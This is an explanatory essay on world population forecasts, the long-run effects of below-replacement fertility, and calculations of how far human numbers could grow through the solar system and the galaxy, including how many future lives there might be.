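Fertility is below replacement from the start, yet the town grows by more than a third over 56 years. In the first step, 270 babies are born while only 100 old people die. The town starts to shrink once the large generation dies, and then loses a tenth of its people every 28 years. Demographers call the delay between low fertility and population decline *momentum*.

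The world is in a similar position. Births probably peaked around 2012, but the population still grows by about 70 million a year, because most of the people now dying belong to much smaller generations.

### Forecasts from 9 to 10.6 billion

The United Nations (2024), in a revision that was still its latest in September 2026, expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly higher and later peak, although the bureau counts about 100 million fewer people alive today. It must therefore expect more births or longer lives from now on. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026) reports that in November the bureau updated its figures for 25 countries and territories, including Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The bureau's world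 total may therefore change.

Two research institutes expect earlier peaks. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) divides people by education as well as age and sex, and asks panels of experts how many children women will have in the long run. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) calculates future fertility from women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), which argues that humanity has already fallen below replacement fertility, gives the lowest recent forecast.

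| Forecast | Peak population | Year | Children per woman in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2026 | 10.6 billion | 2092 | |
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | 2084 | 1.8 |
| IIASA, 2024 | 10.1 billion | about 2080 | 1.7 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 | 1.7 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion | about 2056 | |
| United Nations low variant, 2024 | 8.95 billion | 2053 | 1.3 |

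The UN's low variant assumes that women will have half a child fewer than the UN expects. That difference alone brings the population peak forward by about 30 years and lowers it by more than a billion people. IHME has since lowered its fertility forecast for 2100 to 1.6 children per woman, and expects only six of 204 countries and territories to be above 2.1 by then, according to BioEdge (2026).

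### Is the world already below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put replacement fertility for the whole world at about 2.2 children per woman, partly because some countries have unusually many boys. The UN's figure for actual world fertility in 2026 is 2.23. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate it at 2.19 at most, after adding recent birth statistics from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines.

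They warn against taking the exact year seriously, because the gap is smaller than the likely error in the data. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier dated the crossing to 2023, in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

The size of the peak depends much more on how fertility changes from now on. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries recently had 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. If that shortfall recurred every year for 30 years, it would lower the population by about 50 million. The forecast of 9 billion for 2056 is more than 800 million below the UN's, so nearly all of the disagreement is about future changes in fertility.

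Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the decline to continue because they see no sign of it stopping. They separated the changes in fertility shared by all countries from those specific to each country. The country-specific trend was downward in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and none of these declines was levelling off. In 2025 fertility was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, levels that demographers used to associate with the richest economies.

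They also think that fertility can fall quickly because people can only have whole numbers of children. If half of all women have one child fewer, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3, even though each of them has changed her plans only a little. Slightly higher rent or a slightly later marriage could be enough to rule out another child.

### Testing the UN's expected recovery

The UN's fertility model gradually moves each low-fertility country towards a long-term level, which usually means that fertility rises somewhat. Its designers first estimated the size of this rise from 21 countries where fertility had already risen from a low point, 19 of them in Europe.

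Most such recoveries did not last, according to *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026). By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but has since dropped below 1.5 again in 32 of those 40.

Ciganda and colleagues trained a neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without building in an assumption that fertility would recover. They then compared its 15-year forecasts with those of the UN's model, giving both only the data available in 1995, 2000 or 2006. The typical error was 8.4% for the network and 9.0% for the UN's model, a difference that could be due to chance. The UN's model was clearly worse in countries that started below 1.5 children per woman. Its forecasts there were too high by 0.08 on average, while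 the network's errors roughly cancelled out.

Both models failed in the most extreme cases. In 2006 fertility was below 1.2 children per woman in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. Both models predicted that it would rise in all four, but it fell.

For 2038, the network's forecast averages 1.76 children per woman across 130 countries and territories, compared with 1.81 for the UN and 1.66 for IHME. This suggests that the UN's forecast is too high, but by much less than the half a child between it and the UN's low variant. A peak of 9 billion would therefore require fertility to fall much faster than past experience implies. That could happen, since fertility in Colombia and Thailand has already fallen faster than forecasters expected, but it is far from the most likely outcome on this evidence.

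### How earlier forecasts fared

The UN has forecast world population well over a few decades. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, found that nearly all the UN's forecasts for the year 2000 published since 1957 were within 4% of the actual number. This accuracy was partly due to population momentum. Errors for individual countries were much larger, but they partly cancelled out in the world total.

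Forecasts for 2100 have been less stable. In 2011 the UN's forecast was 10.1 billion people. The UN had raised this to 11.2 billion by 2015, largely because African fertility was falling more slowly than it had assumed, and has since lowered it to 10.2 billion. The upward revisions of the early 2010s did not continue, which is a reason for caution about assuming that the recent downward ones will.

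Judge and colleagues warn that the population could still exceed the forecasts, which rely on a steep fall in fertility in sub-Saharan Africa. Jane O'Sullivan, who criticised Earth4All's low projections, gives the same warning.

The tests by Ciganda and colleagues give this warning some support. In countries where fertility started at or above replacement, both the network and the UN's model forecast about 0.1 too few births per woman. On the other hand, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that official figures already overstate births in some African countries. Many of these countries don't register every birth, so statisticians rely on surveys and censuses, and it may take years to find out who is right. Even O'Sullivan's worry is about how soon growth will end and how high the population will rise first. Bradshaw and colleagues' fitted line levels off near 12 billion, well above all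 these forecasts.

### If fertility stays low

The forecasts mostly stop at 2100, but low fertility has its largest effects later. If women have 1.6 children each and nearly all the girls survive, each generation is about 0.77 times the size of the one before. After ten generations, or nearly 300 years, about 7% of the starting number is left:

0.77<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.07

A population of 10 billion would then have fallen to about 700 million, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. With 1.2 children per woman, it would fall to 1 billion in the 2240s, according to AEI's summary of work by the economist Dean Spears and colleagues.

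Geruso and Spears (2023) calculated that fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate at the time. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 3.6 billion in a 28-year generation. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 0.8 times the last, so the total is:

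3.6 billion × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 3.6 billion ÷ 0.2 = 18 billion

The published figure is probably higher because world fertility would take decades to fall to 1.66, and more babies would be born in the meantime.

Nothing in this arithmetic stops the decline, whereas in Verhulst's equation the room left by a shrinking population would stop it. Michael Geruso and Spears see no such mechanism in modern birth rates. Their paper *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) reports that where lifetime births per woman have fallen low, they have not rebounded.

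These forecasts rely on lifetime fertility figures because yearly ones can mislead. Suppose every woman has two children, but over ten years women keep delaying motherhood, so that the average mother is a year older by the end. About a tenth of the births due in that decade are postponed until after it, and the yearly fertility rate drops to about 1.8. It returns to 2 when the average age stops rising. This partly explains many of the recoveries in Europe's yearly rates after the 1990s. A cash bonus that persuades couples to have children sooner raises the yearly rate for a while, even if nobody has a larger family.

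*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) shows that if fertility returned to replacement, the population would level off at a size that depends on when the recovery came, rather than return to its old size. If a population of 10 billion averaged 1.6 children per woman for 100 years before returning to replacement, it would settle at roughly 4 billion. If the recovery came after 200 years, it would settle at 1.5 billion, and after 300, at about 600 million. The long-run population would then depend little on how many people the Earth could support.

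### Could large families take over?

Averages can hide a small group that is growing. Suppose 1% of those 10 billion people belong to communities in which women have 3.1 children, so that each generation is one and a half times the last, while all other women have 1.6. The world's population falls to about 3.2 billion after six generations and then starts rising, because those communities have become a third of the population. By the tenth generation it is 6.5 billion and growing fast.

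This depends on the children staying in the group or at least keeping its habits. If a third of them in each generation adopt the majority's family size, the group only replaces itself. The world's population then settles at just over 300 million.

Some of the tendency to have many children passes from parents to children, through genes, upbringing or both. Jason Collins and Lionel Page added this inheritance to the UN's fertility model in 2019 and found that fertility in rich countries would rise instead of settling at a low level. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist had reached a similar result in 2014, but found that fertility could stay low if new ways of life that favour small families kept appearing and people from large families kept adopting them, as has broadly happened over the past two centuries.

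Geruso and Spears, quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), also observe that birth rates are low or falling in religious populations as well as secular ones. In a conclusion reproduced in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8 children per woman, but they accept that changes in the population's makeup could alter the outlook. Selection for large families is too slow to prevent a decline over a century. But it needs only one group whose children stay and keep its customs, so over a thousand years it is a strong reason to doubt that the decline would go on forever.

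### Could policy or culture reverse the decline?

Government spending has not done much to raise fertility so far. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to supporting marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 children per woman in a decade, according to Aris. It might have fallen further without this support, and no country has yet tried paying parents anything close to the full cost of raising a child.

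Cultural trends in fertility have reversed before. In England and Wales, fertility fell to about 1.7 children per woman in 1933, and many demographers expected the population to shrink. By 1964 the rate was 2.9. It fell below replacement again in the 1970s and has stayed there. More recently, fertility in Kazakhstan rose from about 1.8 around 2000 to more than 3 in 2021. These cases show that a large recovery is possible and that forecasters may not predict it. But a temporary baby boom only interrupts a decline. To remain stable, a population would need its fertility to keep averaging about 2.1.

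### Would fewer people be better off?

The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, IIASA reports. They reject the idea that every country should aim for replacement fertility. Lutz has long held that a smaller but better-educated workforce can support more retired people, since families and governments can spend more on each child when there are fewer children. In a *Foreign Affairs* review of a book by Spears and Geruso, the political scientist Jennifer Sciubba describes people who fear there will be too few humans as a new kind of catastrophist.

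Fewer people would also put less pressure on land and the climate, but the benefit would come late. Kuruc calculates that if births in the United States fell by 10%, its population in 2050 would be only 2.5% smaller than otherwise, and most of the missing people would be children, who use less energy than adults. Countries have to reduce their emissions long before then.

These arguments mostly concern whether 6 or 8 billion people might live better than 10 billion. Spears and Geruso worry more about a population that never stops shrinking, where having fewer people would also slow invention. Someone could agree with Lutz about this century and still want fertility to recover in the next.

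### Could low fertility cause extinction?

*The Great Filter hypothesis* suggests that low fertility could be a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops civilisations before they can spread through space. If 10 billion people kept averaging 1.6 children per woman, the population would fall to one person after 88 generations, or about 2,500 years.

A small population could die out sooner by bad luck. Diane Cuaresma and colleagues calculated in 2025 that avoiding extinction takes about 2.7 children per woman instead of 2.1, because some women have no children or only sons. The higher threshold matters for single family lines and very small groups. In a population of billions these chance differences average out, so 2.1 is still the right figure for the world today.

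For low fertility alone to cause extinction, every community on Earth would have to stay below replacement for many centuries, including any that valued large families and had whole continents to themselves. Low fertility might be more dangerous combined with another threat, since a plague or war that a population of 10 billion would survive could wipe out a population of 10 million.

### Where famine fits in

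In all of these forecasts, population growth ends because births fall, not because of famine. The forecasters largely assumed this by choosing death rates that keep falling. They don't calculate whether farms can feed 10 billion people, so their results can't rule out a food crisis. IHME comes closest to including scarcity, since it allows crowding to affect how many children people have.

Birth statistics are better evidence than the forecasts, and they support Cohen's remark that populations often grow fastest where food is scarcest. Women in Brazil, one of the world's largest food exporters, have about 1.5 children each, while women in Niger, where hunger is common, have around six. Shortages of housing or parents' time may still matter, but more homes or childcare could ease those shortages even if the Earth could grow no more food.

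## Calculations of growth beyond Earth

Every limit described so far applies to a single planet. Moving into space might relieve crowding on Earth, or it might leave Earth just as crowded but let the total human population keep growing.

### Could emigration relieve the Earth?

The world gains about 70 million people a year, or 190,000 a day. To stop growth by emigration alone, that many people would have to leave Earth permanently every day. SpaceX hopes its Starship rocket will eventually carry 100 passengers, so 1,900 Starships would have to take off each day. Rockets of all kinds reached orbit only about 300 times in 2025, mostly carrying satellites, and fewer than 1,000 people have ever been to orbit.

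Housing the emigrants would be much harder than fuelling their launches. A Starship launch burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane, so 1,900 launches a day would use about 1.2 terawatts, roughly 6% of the world's present energy use. The emigrants would need a new sealed city for 190,000 people every day, and no crew of even eight people has yet lived for long in a sealed habitat without outside supplies.

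The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made the same comparison in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), when the world was gaining 200,000 people a day. He also thought that no civilisation could solve overcrowding through emigration, because medicine will always develop before interstellar travel. Lower death rates would therefore fill a planet long before many people could leave, and its people would have to limit births instead. Growth on Earth has since slowed because births fell.

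Even the great migrations of the past were small relative to today's population growth. *Galactic Civilizations*, by the astronomers William Newman and Carl Sagan (1978), estimates that about 0.03% of the population emigrated each year during the European settlement of North America in the eighteenth century. The same share of today's world population would be 2.5 million people a year, less than 4% of the yearly increase.

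A small group of emigrants could still double the human population in the long run, even though their departure would not noticeably reduce the number of people on Earth. If 10,000 settlers and their descendants increased by 1% a year, they would number 8.3 billion, as many as live on Earth today, after about 1,370 years.

### How many people could the solar system hold?

In 1974 the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that people live in artificial habitats instead of on other planets. His largest design was a pair of cylinders, 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across, which would spin to imitate gravity and use mirrors to let in sunlight. It could hold between 200,000 and 20 million people, depending on how closely they lived. Builders would take material from the Moon at first and later from the asteroids. O'Neill thought humanity could grow to at least 20,000 times its 1974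 population, or about 80 trillion people.

In *Mining the Sky* (1996), the planetary scientist John Lewis estimated that the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter contains enough metal, water and other materials to support about 10 quadrillion people, more than a million times the present population.

Both totals depend on how much material each person needs. The belt's mass is about 2.4 billion billion tonnes, which is 30,000 tonnes per person for O'Neill's 80 trillion people and 240 tonnes per person for Lewis's 10 quadrillion. A ring-shaped habitat for 10,000 people, designed in a 1975 NASA study, needed about 1,000 tonnes per person, nearly all of it for radiation shielding. At that rate the belt could hold 2.4 quadrillion people. Larger habitats need less shielding per person, so Lewis's figure is conceivable, but it requires machines that can mine the whole belt and habitats that waste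 almost nothing. If habitats lost 0.1% of their material to space each year, half of it would be gone in about 700 years.

Cost is a more immediate problem. Newman and Sagan reported that even optimists expected O'Neill's early colonies, for about 10,000 people, to cost far more than $100 billion, or over $10 million per resident.

Sunlight sets a higher limit than the asteroids do. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts (38 followed by 25 zeros). If people captured all of it and used 10 kilowatts each, it would support:

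3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>4</sup> = 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> people

That is nearly five trillion times today's population, but growth of 1% a year would reach it in about 2,900 years. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that advanced civilisations might surround their stars with orbiting collectors to capture this much light.

In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, NASA engineer Harry Jones calculated how long each step outwards would last. He started with a population that already uses all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

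| Where people collect sunlight | Compared with the sunlight reaching the Earth | Extra growth at 1.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A disc as wide as the orbit of communications satellites | 44 times | 345 years |
| A disc as wide as the Moon's orbit | 3,640 times | 750 years |
| All around the Sun | 2.2 billion times | 1,967 years |

Building material would probably run short before sunlight did. If people divided the material of all four rocky planets, including the Earth, among 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> people, each would get about 300 kilograms. Most of the remaining planetary material is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. At Lewis's figure of 240 tonnes per person, the rocky planets would be enough for 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> people, a number that 1% annual growth would reach in about 2,260 years. Needing 800 times as much material per person would therefore end growth less than 700 years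 sooner.

A civilisation might get past the sunlight limit by using the Sun itself as fuel. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, note that a star turns only a small fraction of its mass into light. If people could convert the Sun's entire mass into energy over ten billion years, they would have about 1,500 times as much power as sunlight provides. Nobody knows how to do this, and it would allow only another 730 years of 1% growth.

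### The limit set by the speed of light

After filling the solar system, people would have to move to other stars to keep growing, and nothing can travel faster than light. Suppose settlers spread outwards from the Sun in all directions at a constant speed, v. After t years they occupy a sphere of volume:

V = (4/3) × π × (vt)<sup>3</sup>

The sphere's yearly proportional growth is then:

(dV/dt) ÷ V = 3/t

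If settlers spread out from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they occupy is growing by 3% a year after 100 years, by 1% after 300 years, and by 0.1% after 3,000 years. If stars are spread evenly and each can support only a limited number of people, the population can't keep growing faster than the volume. Faster ships don't raise these percentages, because the speed cancels out when they are calculated. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would occupy a sphere one-thousandth as large as settlers travelling at light speed, but both spheres would be growing by 1% a year after 300 years.

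Von Hoerner assumed that the edge of settlement would move outward slowly at first and speed up only as fast as population growth required. If the population grows by 2% a year and each new world is as crowded as the last, the settled volume must also grow by 2% a year. The edge reaches the speed of light when the settled sphere has a radius of 150 light-years. He estimated that there are 30,000 habitable planets within that distance and calculated that people would fill them in 500 years. After that, population growth would have to slow down, however good the technology.

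He seems to have overcounted the planets. He gives a density of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), which puts about 31,000 stars inside the sphere, not the 500,000 he states. If 6% of them have a habitable planet, as he assumed, there are only about 1,900 such planets, and people would fill them in less than 400 years.

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeats the calculation with growth of 0.87 to 1.23% a year and newer estimates of how common Earth-like planets are. The edge of the settled region then reaches the speed of light after 800 to 1,400 years, when it is 230 to 330 light-years from Earth and people have settled about 100,000 worlds. If the population has stopped growing, people can spread at any pace.

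These calculations count planets, but people could make room for far more growth around each star by building habitats. Even if every star shone as brightly as the Sun, and people could use all of that light and reach new stars at the speed of light, growth would soon exceed the supply of stars. In less than 1,900 years, a population that started from a full solar system and grew by 1% a year would need more stars than it could reach. Filling the solar system at that rate takes 2,900 years, so growth at 1% could last less than 5,000 years in total.

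Harry Jones writes that settling the galaxy would allow exponential growth to continue. At 1% a year, a population that had filled one star's surroundings would need all 250 billion or so stars in the galaxy about 2,600 years later. But he estimates that settlers would take between 1 million and 15 million years to reach them all.

Growth could continue after that, but ever more slowly. The settled volume doubles each time the radius increases by 26%, which takes 78 years when settlement is 300 years old and 7,800 years when it is 30,000 years old. Growth would slow even more because our galaxy is a disc only about 1,000 light-years thick. Once settlers reached its upper and lower surfaces, they could spread only sideways, and the growth rate would fall from 3/t towards 2/t, where t is the age of settlement.

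### Why settlement might be very slow

Newman and Sagan thought settlers would come nowhere near the speed of light, even if their ships did. They borrowed equations that biologists had used to describe how muskrats spread across Europe after people released them there in 1905. In their version, the population of each region follows Verhulst's equation and levels off at a carrying capacity. People also move at random, like a drunkard staggering between lampposts, but they are more likely to leave crowded places. The edge of settlement then moves outwards at a steady speed, roughly:

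speed = √(r × D)

Here r is the growth rate of an uncrowded population. D measures how readily people move, and it depends on the share who emigrate each year and the distance between habitable worlds.

They assumed growth of 0.01% a year, reasoning that a civilisation that survived long enough to build starships would have learned to keep its numbers steady. They set emigration at one person in 100 million a year, equivalent to today's world sending out one ship of 10,000 people about every century. With habitable worlds about 10 light-years apart, the edge of settlement advances by only a few light-years every million years, which is slower than the Voyager probes travel.

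At this speed, settlers from the nearest other civilisation would need about 30 million years to reach us. If their population didn't grow, they would need 13 billion years, almost the age of the universe. The same number of people would then be spread over more and more worlds, so crowding would ease and fewer would leave.

Newman and Sagan described their result as only weakly dependent on the numbers they chose. The speed of settlement depends on the square root of the growth rate, so growth has to be 100 times as fast to make settlement 10 times as fast. But the range of plausible numbers is enormous. If a population grew by 1% a year and people emigrated as often as eighteenth-century Europeans did, the edge of settlement would move about 1,700 times as fast, roughly half a per cent of the speed of light, and could cross the galaxy in about 20 million years. Newman and Sagan thought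 so much emigration between stars would be far too expensive.

They also disagreed with an earlier simulation by Eric Jones, in which every full world keeps sending out settlers and the galaxy fills in about 10 million years. In their model, nearly all settlers come from the edge of the settled region, because older worlds need their resources for the people they already have and are too far from the nearest empty worlds. That assumption is reasonable if ships are expensive relative to a planet's output, but a civilisation using even a millionth of its star's light would have more than 10 million times our present energy supply.

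### Is fast expansion sustainable?

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked about other civilisations, "Where are they?" The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and most estimates of the time needed to settle it range from 1 million to 100 million years. If technological civilisations are common, one of them should have arrived by now. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox assumes civilisations keep growing exponentially. They argue that such growth on Earth has often or always used up the resources it depended on. If the same is true elsewhere, fast-growing civilisations collapse before they fill the galaxy or soon afterwards, while slow-growing ones survive but haven't had time to reach us. Either kind could exist without us having noticed.

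One of their examples of collapse is Easter Island, but more recent evidence suggests that its population didn't crash until slave raiders arrived. Their argument from the speed of light is a stronger reason to think exponential growth must end. But growth can slow without a collapse, as it is now doing on Earth, and a civilisation doesn't need exponential growth to fill the galaxy. Settlers advancing at a constant 1% of the speed of light would cross it in about 10 million years. Limits on growth can therefore explain why nobody has come only if they make expansion extremely slow or stop it altogether.

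*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright et al., 2014) objects that the argument treats all the settlements as a single civilisation that survives or fails as a whole. In human prehistory, many tribes exhausted their land and disappeared, but people still spread across the world because other tribes had moved on. Settlements around different stars could multiply in the same way. If each lasted only 1,000 years but founded two others that survived to do the same, their number would double every generation until they ran out of nearby stars. Unsustainable growth would prevent this only if almost every settlement failed before sending out a ship.

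Groups also differ in how much they want to expand. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention the !Kung San of the Kalahari as intelligent people whose numbers did not grow exponentially. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) replies that expanding societies, not the San, settled most of the Earth. Even if most people preferred to stay, the few who left would found the new settlements, and their descendants might share their taste for moving. The paper accepts that expansion between stars could be much harder to sustain than expansion across a planet.

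People might also leave for reasons other than crowding. Harry Jones expects military rivalry and profit to drive the first moves into space. A religious group might go to live by its own rules, or a government might want a second home for humanity in case of disaster. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis compare ten scenarios for human civilisation 1,000 years from now. In one, people use resources from Venus to Neptune but consume only about a third more energy than today.

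The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence about human growth, since there may be no other civilisations. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that this absence doesn't prove humanity must grow more slowly to survive, and that exponential growth might be safe until people have filled a solar system.

### How many lives are still to come?

The number of people who will ever live depends on how long humanity lasts as well as how many people can live at once. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, note that humanity would have about 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. At the current 130 million births a year, that would mean 26 trillion more people. Life on Earth might remain possible for about a billion years. Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that people who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could survive at least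 a thousand times as long.

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the number of future lives in three scenarios, counting 100 years as a life. If Earth had a population of a billion for a billion years, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If biological humans spread as far as they could through the universe, there would be at least 10<sup>32</sup>. If computers ran simulated human minds instead, there could be 10<sup>52</sup>.

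In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Toby Newberry estimated that the expected number of future lives is about 10<sup>30</sup>, most of them digital. An expected number is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is, so it can be enormous even if the most likely future has few lives. For example, a 1% chance of 10<sup>32</sup> lives and a 99% chance of almost none gives an expected number of 10<sup>30</sup>. With very pessimistic odds of humanity spreading through space, Newberry's estimate falls only to about 10<sup>28</sup>.

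| Estimate | Lives still to come | What the total mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Today's births for 200,000 years | 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Duration |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10<sup>16</sup> | Duration |
| Bostrom, biological people in space | 10<sup>32</sup> | Capacity and duration |
| Bostrom, digital minds | 10<sup>52</sup> | Computing power and duration |
| Newberry, expected number | 10<sup>30</sup> | The chance of a long future in space with digital minds |

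Digital minds raise the totals so much partly because of how Bostrom counted biological people. In an earlier paper (2003), he assumed that each star could support 10 billion biological humans or about 10<sup>25</sup> simulated ones, a million billion times as many. But 10 billion is roughly the population of one settled planet. If habitats used all of a star's light, a star like the Sun could power 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> biological people at 10 kilowatts each, and digital minds would outnumber them by only about 260 to 1. The remaining difference comes from his assumption that a simulated mind would need only about 40 watts. Nobody has yet simulated a human brain, so that figure could be wrong by a large factor.

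It is also uncertain whether such a simulation would be conscious. Newberry counts in "human-life-equivalents", which avoids calling every digital mind a person but leaves open how much a digital mind's life should count.

### What low fertility does to these totals

The larger totals require people, or whoever runs the computers, to fill the available space. If fertility settles below replacement and does not recover, future births have an upper limit, such as Geruso and Spears's 30 billion. That limit stays the same however many people the asteroid belt could support and however long the Sun lasts. Even if each generation were 99% the size of the last, there would be only about 100 times as many births as in the present generation, or 360 billion. This is less than a billion-billionth of Newberry's expected number.

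Low fertility could also prevent settlement. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take 1,000 years to go 10 light-years. If 10,000 people set out and women on board averaged 1.6 children, about one person would be alive at the end of the journey. If they averaged much more than replacement, the ship would run out of room. The passengers would have to keep their numbers steady for some 36 generations, then have larger families on arrival.

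Darren Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that falling birth rates explain the Fermi paradox. Any intelligent species would invent medicine and contraception, have fewer young as it grew richer, and eventually have too few workers and inventors to build starships. But if a single species, or a single group within one, kept having large families, it could still spread between the stars over millions of years.

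Groups that keep having large families might be more common far from Earth, because children in a settlement many light-years away would have no small-family majority to join. A settlement whose people kept having large families could grow until it filled its surroundings, while settlements with small families died out. But its people could still come to prefer small families, as people on Earth have done without any outside example.

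People could copy digital minds as long as they had computers and power, so birth rates would not limit their numbers. The number of minds would depend on what the owners of the computers wanted, or on what the minds wanted if they were free to choose. Either group might decide to run far fewer minds than a star could power, just as parents today have fewer children than the Earth could feed.
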